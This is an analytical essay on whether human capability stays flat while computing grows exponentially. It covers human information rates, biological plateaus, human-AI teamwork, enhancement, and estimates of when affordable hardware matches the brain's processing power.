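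Typing is their main example. An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters per word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, which might suggest five or six bits per keystroke, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit of new information. The typist's rate is therefore:

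2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when copying random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard they press the keys, because that doesn't affect the text.

People process information slowly even when finger speed is not the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which gives 12 bits per second for perception alone. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Across the tasks that Zheng and Meister collected, rates range from about 5 bits per second for pressing the right button in response to a signal to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects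 at a glance.

The senses collect far more information than behaviour expresses. Each cone cell, which detects colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second. This is about a hundred million times the information rate of behaviour, and Zheng and Meister consider the gap unexplained.

The ratio depends on where one measures the input. The same authors estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, because the retina has already compressed the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig eyes. That would still leave a millionfold gap.

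The estimate for behaviour has drawn more criticism. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which a measure that counts only deliberate choices leaves out. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes constant small corrections in many muscles, and they say this kind of control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system.

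Zheng and Meister had considered a related objection, that the brain absorbs a great deal without our noticing. They cite kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This calculation concerns learning and does not measure how much information flows through a body in motion. Meister told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that the measured tasks mostly involve conscious processing. He said that a faster unconscious rate was possible in principle but that he had seen no evidence for one.

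The result also depends on what counts as a different action. Speech carries about 39 bits per second when counted in sounds and about 13 when counted in words, according to estimates collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks, so they do not show what a different output channel might allow.

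The evidence for Premise 2 is limited because nobody has measured the same task in the same way over many decades. However, laboratory experiments from the 1950s and recent gaming contests give rates of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that the limit has not changed much. The figure also measures only the choices a brain produces, not its processing power. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second by itself, so dividing a computer's operations per second by 10 would greatly exaggerate its lead over the brain.

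### Height and athletic records

Between the generations born in 1896 and 1996, average adult height rose by 8.3 centimetres for women and 8.8 for men, according to worldwide data reviewed in *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* (Marck, Antero and colleagues, 2017). The main causes were better food, hygiene and health care in childhood. In the tallest countries of Europe and North America, the rise stopped about three decades before the review, and in some African countries people have become shorter. American professional basketball players, whom teams select for height, have averaged about two metres since 1984.

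Athletic records show the same pattern. They improved through most of the century, but in the 800 metres, the high jump and the shot put, the ten best performances of each year have been nearly level since about 1980. Marck and colleagues interpret the plateaus in sport, height and lifespan as signs that humans are close to their biological limits. In 2004, another group extended straight lines fitted to Olympic 100-metre times and predicted that women would outrun men by 2156.

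Nine more years of records allow a partial check. The first six rows of the table cover the three events above, and the rest cover the marathon and a swimming race.

| Event | World record at the end of 2016 | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's 800 m | 1:40.91 (2012) | unchanged |
| Women's 800 m | 1:53.28 (1983) | unchanged |
| Men's high jump | 2.45 m (1993) | unchanged |
| Women's high jump | 2.09 m (1987) | 2.10 m (2024) |
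| Men's shot put | 23.12 m (1990) | 23.56 m (2023) |
| Women's shot put | 22.63 m (1987) | unchanged |
| Men's marathon | 2:02:57 (2014) | 2:00:35 (2023) |
| Women's marathon | 2:15:25 (2003) | 2:09:56 (2024) |
| Men's 100 m freestyle | 46.91 s (2009) | 46.40 s (2024) |

The plateau has mostly held. Four of the nine records did not change, and only the women's marathon improved by more than 2%. Marathon runners began using shoes with stiff plates and springier foam in this period, so their faster times reflect equipment as well as physiology. The swimming record is stronger evidence against a fixed limit. The 2009 time dates from the era of full-body suits, which improved top swimmers' performances by about 3% before the sport banned them in 2010. Fifteen years later, a swimmer beat that time without such a suit.

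Doping makes any plateau harder to interpret. Marck and colleagues link the last burst of records, in the 1980s and 1990s, partly to drugs, and stricter testing since then could have hidden a slow natural improvement. Testing has not eliminated doping, and the holder of the women's marathon record received a three-year ban in 2025 over a test taken after she set the record. Either way, the changes amount to a few per cent over several decades.

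Average fitness is separate from biological capacity. Young men in several northern and western European countries have become weaker and have less endurance than before, probably because they move less.

### Lifespan and life expectancy

Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122, had the longest life on record. Nobody has reached 120 since. The closest was Kane Tanaka of Japan, who died in 2022 at 119. The number of people over 100 has grown sharply since 1997, and a larger group should produce more extreme cases, so the unbroken record is some evidence of a limit on human lifespan. The evidence is weak because it rests on one exceptional person, and demographers still dispute whether a limit exists.

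Life expectancy, the average length of life at current death rates, is the clearest linear trend in human biology. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) tracked the highest national life expectancy for women in each year from 1840 to 2000. This record rose from about 45 years to almost 85, at a nearly constant 2.4 years per decade. Experts had repeatedly announced a maximum, only for the record to pass it, often within a few years. Oeppen and Vaupel saw no sign that the rise was levelling off.

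Life expectancy has risen linearly, but the causes of the rise have changed. Most of the gain in the first half of the twentieth century came from saving children, and preventing an infant's death adds decades to a life. In the healthiest countries, less than 1% of infants now die, so further gains have to come from old people living longer, and preventing a death at 85 adds only a few years.

Record life expectancy has risen more slowly since 2000, when Japanese women held the record at 84.6 years. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 89 in 2019, but Japan's health ministry reported 87.5 for women that year, before the pandemic, and 87.1 for 2024. Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, found that improvement in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 across ten long-lived or wealthy populations. They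 expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, following people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between those born in 1900 and those born in 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months per birth year. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the paper forecasts gains of only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year. Many of these people are still alive, so a medical breakthrough could prove the forecast wrong. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman predicted that within 15 years, medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year, but Marck and colleagues call such promises false hopes.

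### How constant "roughly constant" is

Converted to the same interval, the trends look like this:

| Measure | Period | Change per decade | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, from skulls | last 3,000 to 10,000 years | 0 to −0.5 cm³ | flat or slowly falling |
| Space inside the skull, Massachusetts | births 1930s–1970s | +22 ml | rising, with shrinking gains |
| Genetic score for education, Iceland | births 1910–1990 | −0.01 standard deviations | slowly falling |
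| Intelligence test scores | 1909–2013 | +2.8 points | roughly linear, now falling in some countries |
| Information rate of behaviour | 1950s–2020s | no visible trend | probably flat |
| Adult height | births 1896–1996 | +0.8 to 0.9 cm | levelling off in the tallest countries |
| Longest lifespan | since 1997 | none | flat |
| Record female life expectancy | 1840–2000 | +2.4 years | linear, slower since |

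Several of these measures have changed too much to be called constant. Linear growth describes only test scores and life expectancy, and only for a time. None has grown exponentially at a rate that matters for this comparison. Life expectancy and the volume inside the skull have changed fastest in percentage terms, by about 2 to 5% per decade. AI chip performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, a rate that would multiply it more than fiftyfold in a decade.

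Even if human biological capacity grew faster, the date at which machines catch up would barely change. If it grew by 10% in a decade, well above any change in the table that can be expressed as a percentage, machines would need log₂(1.1), or about 0.14, extra doublings. At 1.7 years per doubling, that would delay them by less than three months.

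## Humans with tools, institutions and biological enhancement

People rarely work unaided. An engineer relies on written notes, algebra, software and colleagues, and can do things that nobody could have done 10,000 years ago, although human biology has barely changed since then. One objection to the argument is therefore that Premise 2 should be about what people can do together and with tools, which has grown enormously, rather than what they can do unaided.

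### Shared knowledge and tools

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) attributes human cleverness mainly to the knowledge that people share and pass on, and much less to raw brainpower. Most inventions recombine existing ideas, which helps explain why people so often invent the same thing independently, as happened with calculus, radio and the telephone. An earlier paper, *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016), described whole societies as "collective brains".

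A collective brain can grow while individual brains stay the same. In models of cultural evolution, a larger population produces more new ideas and is less likely to lose rare skills. Closer contact helps ideas combine, although too much contact can lead everyone to adopt an inferior solution early. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely vanished after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

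Pacific islands with more people had more sophisticated fishing tools, and innovation in Britain rose after 1840, when anyone could post a letter for a penny, according to Harvard Magazine (2023). This evidence is only suggestive, because many other things differed between the islands and changed in Britain during those years. A study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 controls for more such differences by comparing people with the same surname, and so a roughly similar family background. They produced more patents when they lived in counties with a more diverse population.

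The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that someone with all our innate abilities but none of our background could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library. He attributed the difference to artifacts, language, methods and training, which let people break a large problem into steps small enough for a human mind. In his view, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and aids, while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

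Engelbart used an imaginary writing machine that could quickly copy passages from old drafts to illustrate how one better tool would change many of the methods that depend on it. The machine would at first only save typing, but a writer who could rearrange text easily would also draft more freely, keep more elaborate files and attempt more complicated arguments. Engelbart expected gains in intellectual effectiveness comparable to the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

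Output per person is a rough measure of what people achieve with tools, institutions and biological enhancement. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) combines three datasets into a series that starts in year 1 and is adjusted for inflation and differences in living costs. The world economy began to accelerate only after 1820, according to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024). Devpolicy's *Explaining growth from the dawn of humanity* (2022) reports that output per person rose about 14-fold worldwide and 20-fold in most of the developed world between 1820 and 2018.

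The worldwide rise in output averages 1.3% a year, which doubles it about every 52 years. If human capability includes tools and institutions, it has grown exponentially, but about thirty times more slowly than the performance per dollar of AI chips. Machines would take 35 years to close a millionfold gap if the human level doubled every 52 years, compared with 34 if it stayed fixed. The comparison is loose, because output measures the value of what people produce, not how hard a problem they can solve.

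### The human share of joint work

Defenders of the original argument can reply that the machine is the part of this system that grows. Engelbart himself separated the processes inside a person from those inside an artifact. Suppose a person and a machine contribute equally today, their contributions add together, and the machine's contribution doubles every 1.7 years. After 17 years they produce about 500 times as much as at the start, but the person contributes less than a thousandth of the total.

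When work needs both people and machines, the steps that only people can do limit how much faster it can get. If a ten-hour job includes one hour that only a person can do, even an infinitely fast machine would make the job only ten times faster. The person remains essential until a machine can do that step too.

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In freestyle chess, players may use any programs and helpers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005, beating a team of grandmasters in the final (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Some of their opponents had Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, 1,000 points higher. In games without computers, a lead of that size means an expected score above 99%, so skill at working with the programs evidently mattered more in this tournament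 than skill at chess.

It is less clear how much such teams added to what the computers could do alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers alone, using a stronger, later program to judge the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched that program's choices, but the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

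By 2014, teams of people and chess programs had only a narrow lead over programs playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports a score of 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, equivalent to about 40 Elo points. People could consult several programs at once and decide which positions deserved deeper analysis, but they also lost time and made errors operating them. Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with the white pieces, which they had slightly more often, so much of the lead came from prepared openings.

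Three years later the lead had disappeared. In a forum thread, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by Ozymandias and Steamhammer, one participant rated the entrants after 20 rounds. Among entrants who had played more than a game or two, programs playing alone had the top two ratings, 2600 and 2594, and the best three teams had 2587 to 2589. These differences are far too small to rank anyone over 20 games, and the participant had corrected some results by his own judgement.

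Correspondence chess players may use computers and have days or weeks for each move. Jon Edwards won the world championship that ended in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from an apparent forfeit. Only one of the championship's other 120 games ended in a normal win. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that a few years earlier he could still win by finding moves the programs had missed. In one championship game, he had a four-step plan that no program could foresee, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws.

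Draws in chess are weak evidence that the people on a team add nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so even a much better team could not beat an opponent who made no mistakes, whereas most work has no such limit.

### Experiments with AI assistants

Experiments on other tasks compare people working with AI to people alone, and sometimes to the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their similar analysis from 2024 mostly covered older kinds of AI. The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

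| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Human with AI, compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. On average, though, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better at the task alone. The second comparison in the 2026 analysis uses only 171 results, and its margin of error includes the 2024 figure, so it does not show that teams have become worse.

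Whether people and AI do better together than either does alone depends on which is better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a case in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. Working with the AI made people much more accurate, but they also overruled it when it was right.

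People can also follow an AI's advice when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20 and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms.

These findings support the reply more than the objection. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and adding a person has lowered performance on tasks where the AI was already better. A team could avoid this loss by leaving such tasks to the AI, but that would reduce people's share of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, so a person may still help by doing the parts that the AI does badly. They treat this finding as exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

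The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems in it are older than those now in use. Most of the experiments measure performance on an assigned task, which leaves out the work of deciding what is worth doing.

### Embryo selection

People might also try to speed up biology itself. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have a laboratory read the DNA of several embryos and choose one by its polygenic score. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted scores, multiplied by how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo is likely to be. That number is about 1.54 for the best of ten embryos and about 2.5 for the best of 100, so ten times as many embryos increase the gain by only about 60%.

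*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, which gives an expected gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten. Achieving this would have required much better genetic predictors than existed at the time. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimates a gain of about 2.5 points with the polygenic scores then available. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect, a company that sells embryo screening, was promising clients a gain of more than six points, but the company has a commercial interest in a high figure.

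Even the largest of these gains would arrive slowly. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. By then, the performance per dollar of AI chips will have grown more than 25,000-fold if it keeps doubling every 1.7 years. The biological gain would also reach only children conceived by IVF, a small minority.

Shulman and Bostrom considered a way to select embryos over several generations without waiting for each generation to grow up. In the laboratory, scientists would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, combine them into new embryos and select again. Shulman and Bostrom thought ten rounds might add as much as 130 IQ points, which would be far outside the range of IQ tests. When they wrote, researchers had made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not in humans. Children born from the final round would still need two decades to grow up.

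### Brain implants

An implant could take effect within an adult's lifetime. Most current devices record signals from the brain's surface or interior and translate them into text or movement. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, with about one word in four wrong. That is about 5 bits per second by the method Zheng and Meister used for typists, before allowing for errors. In 2024 the implant company Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for its first user, who was moving a cursor.

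An implant bypasses only the fingers and the tongue, so better electrodes may not raise these rates much if the limit of about 10 bits per second lies in human thought. Caltech, where Zheng and Meister did their research, therefore concludes that brains would communicate through an implant at the same speed. Zheng and Meister also doubt that most paralysed people need an implant, since most can dictate text and direct a robot with a few spoken words.

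Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in the question, replied in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He largely accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second for behaviour, but says this does not mean a crude device would be enough. A camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few bytes of data.

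Angle's main argument concerns experience and control. Describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. A paralysed person could play a ball game by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss the feeling of playing. Angle makes a good case for using implants to restore sight and movement. He does not claim that they would make people think faster, and suggests that human thinking may limit people more than their bodies do.

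### Kurzweil's merger with machines

In Kurzweil's 2001 essay, only "unenhanced humans" become unable to keep up with technology. He predicted that the next great change would be from biological thinking to a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking, in which people become "vastly smarter as we merge with our technology". He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and a thousand times as fast as today's, making a millennium of progress in a year. The flat line in his argument therefore represents the biological part of a person, and he expects the enhanced person to improve along with the machines.

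The limit of 10 bits per second is a problem for this plan if the machine part depends on instructions from the brain. It matters less if the machine part thinks independently, as Kurzweil intends, but then almost all the growth again comes from the machine. He accepted this, and expected nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. He still called the result a human civilisation, because its machines would derive from human biology and, in his view, people already live in a human-machine civilisation. By that definition, machines never overtake humanity, even though the biological brain would by then do almost none of the thinking.

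## When computers match the processing power of a brain

Moravec and Kurzweil compare machines and brains on a single chart. The vertical axis shows how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, on a logarithmic scale, so computing appears as a rising line. The human brain appears as a flat line at the number of calculations per second a computer would need to do the same work. The forecast is the date when the lines cross. The rising line comes from price data, but the height of the flat line can't be measured directly and has to be estimated.

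### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it unusually well. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. In his account, each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

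1 million detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In an earlier version of this estimate, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got a tenth of this figure. He later explained that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

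Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's processing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measure of that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for the estimate.

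The first step is also open to doubt. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objects that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain would give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives these higher numbers little weight because the networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

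### Kurzweil's count of connections

Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

The last factor is the most questionable. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil derived a similar total from the five milliseconds a connection takes to reset, which would allow at most 200 signals a second. Neurons fire far less often. A study of the brain's energy supply cited by Carlsmith found that an average of 1.8 signals per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so Kurzweil's rate is 200 to 2,000 times too high if a calculation means one signal crossing one connection. The total could still be about right if a computer needs many calculations to reproduce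 the effect of each signal.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the full version of his study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computing in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can, given the right software.

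Carlsmith's main method resembles Kurzweil's. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal to cover complications and learning, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. This range also covers computing whether each neuron fires. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrived, would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

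A second method, which Moravec also used, scales up from the computing power needed for a task that computers already perform. Carlsmith applied it to vision. An image-recognition network that classifies ten pictures a second, roughly a person's rate, uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. If fully human recognition takes 100 times as much and uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain's capacity is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up".

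The third method uses physics to estimate an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, and an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform about 10^21 eight-bit operations per second. This doesn't strictly cap the processing power needed to match a brain, because the brain may not compute by erasing bits as chips do.

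Carlsmith discusses the fourth method, which is based on communication, only briefly. The research group AI Impacts estimated how fast signals pass between neurons and compared this with the speed at which supercomputers follow links through a large network. Using the supercomputers' usual ratio of communication to arithmetic, the group estimated the brain's processing power at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

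Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

Counting parts can also produce badly wrong estimates, as he shows with a computer chip. NVIDIA's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might multiply these figures and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second, but it performs about 10^14. The same mistake could make estimates for the brain much too high. They could also be too low if important processing takes place inside neurons or synapses.

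For this reason, Carlsmith avoids calling any number the brain's "equivalent". An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, even though the bridge contains no bricks. In the same way, his figures are amounts of computing power that would probably be enough to match the brain, and a better design might need far less.

### The crossing date

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. At 16 bits per operation, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second, and Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, cost about $11,000. Getting that down to $1,000 takes log₂(11.4), or about 3.5, doublings in computing power per dollar. At 1.7 years per doubling, that would take about six years, until around the start of 2032.

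The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. Its last two rows come from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom on what it would take to emulate a brain (copy its workings in software). Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, reports that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s the most plausible requirements, depending on the level of biological detail.

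| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost at the end of 2025 | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | $110 | before 2023 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,100 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | $11,000 | about 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $230,000 | about 2039 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | $1.1 million | about 2043 |
| Emulation of firing neurons | 10^18 | $11 million | about 2049 |
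| Emulation of neurons' electrical detail | 10^22 | $110 billion | about 2071 |

Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. With linear growth, a target 10,000 times as high would take about 10,000 times as long to reach. With exponential growth, it takes 13 years longer at one doubling a year, the approximate pace Kurzweil expected, and 23 years longer at the current pace, which is still a large uncertainty in a forecast.

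The $1,000 budget matters almost as much. Moravec chose it because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. Grace found this budget far too low. She calculated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces someone earning $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, whereas a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week would cost 16 cents an hour. Raising the budget to $1 million brings every date in the table forward by ten doublings, or 17 years. A computer matching Kurzweil's figure for the brain would then have been affordable since about 2022.

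### How the forecasts turned out

Kurzweil forecast in a 2001 essay that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. At the end of 2025, it bought less than a two-hundredth of that. Even the best-value chip in Epoch AI's data, a Google processor priced at what Google pays to have it made, fell short by a factor of about 90. Inflation explains less than one of the eight doublings by which $1,000 of computing fell short of the forecast. Using lower-precision numbers would not close the gap either, because even with single-bit operations, $1,000 would have bought only a fourteenth of the forecast. Kurzweil also assumed that specialised hardware would make neural network calculations at least 100 times cheaper, but the comparison already includes that saving because AI chips are specialised hardware.

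The forecast failed mainly because Kurzweil assumed too short a doubling time. His formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000, so reaching his target required 23 doublings in about 23 years. From that starting point, computing power per $1,000 doubled 15 times in the 26 years to the end of 2025, or once every 1.7 years. His later forecasts were also too early. In his 2005 book, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. At the current pace, that will happen about a decade later.

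In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 and that progress towards a singularity in 2045 was on schedule. That figure amounts to one doubling about every 16 months. By then he had also lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^14 calculations per second, a two-hundredth of his 2001 figure. The lower estimate offsets almost all of the shortfall in his hardware forecast, so whether the forecast succeeded depends on which of the two estimates one uses.

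Moravec's forecast was more accurate. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030, and AI chips now deliver about that much per $1,000. The match is only approximate, because these chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and an instruction is not quite the same as a 16-bit operation. By 2009, Moravec had lost some confidence in the date and thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

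### Memory, communication and energy

A computer that performs enough operations per second may still have too little memory to store what a brain does. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. He didn't see memory as a separate problem, because computers had always had about one byte of it for each instruction per second. That ratio no longer holds, because the speed of NVIDIA's AI chips has doubled more than twice as often as their memory capacity.

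A hundred terabytes of DDR5 memory would have cost about $435,000 in October 2025 and $2.4 million eleven months later. Even from the lower price, memory per dollar would have to double nearly nine times for that much to cost $1,000. If each doubling took eight years, the average for NVIDIA's data-centre chips between 2007 and 2025, $1,000 of memory would match the brain's in the 2090s. At twice that pace, it would do so around 2060. Disk storage is much cheaper, and AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* put the price of enough for a brain at $300 to $3,000 in 2015. But disks are far too slow to supply a running simulation, which may need to read each synapse's value many times a second.

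More computing can sometimes substitute for memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program generated them again at every step. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a moderately detailed emulation of a human brain would need the memory of a cluster close in size to Colossus, the supercomputer of the AI company xAI. It also warns that the links between chips can limit such a system even when it has enough memory.

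Comparing how fast computers and brains pass signals gives yet another date. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimated that a computer matching the brain on this measure would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and projected that this would fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years. Grace put the cost of matching Moravec's figure for the brain's calculations at about $3 an hour in 2015.

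The brain's strongest advantage is its energy use. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, but draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. This hardly matters for a single chip, whose electricity costs about seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. It matters much more for Kurzweil's comparison with all human brains together, because eight billion H100s would draw 5.6 trillion watts, more than the world's entire electricity supply.

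### Hardware without software

Matching a brain's processing power does not produce a program that thinks. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to the emulation report, a modern GPU could easily run a simulation of this nervous system. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built one that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers had enough computing power but did not know enough about what each neuron does.

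Machine learning avoids part of this problem by finding the program through training, but training takes much more computing than running the finished program. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses 10^10 operations to label one picture but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. A $1,000 computer that could run a humanlike program might therefore be too slow to train one.

Moravec answered that a large computer can do the training once, and any number of smaller machines can then run copies of the result. This is sound, but it undermines his price threshold. He doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. If the result can be copied, the developer gets far more than one worker for the money. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

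Defenders of the comparison accept that powerful hardware is not enough, but argue that the lack of it has held AI back. Moravec pointed out that computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while most AI researchers' machines stayed at about a million instructions per second because their budgets shrank. From 1990 their computers doubled in power every year, and programs soon began to recognise speech and steer cars on roads. Methods and data also improved in those years, so this history does not show how much of the progress came from hardware.

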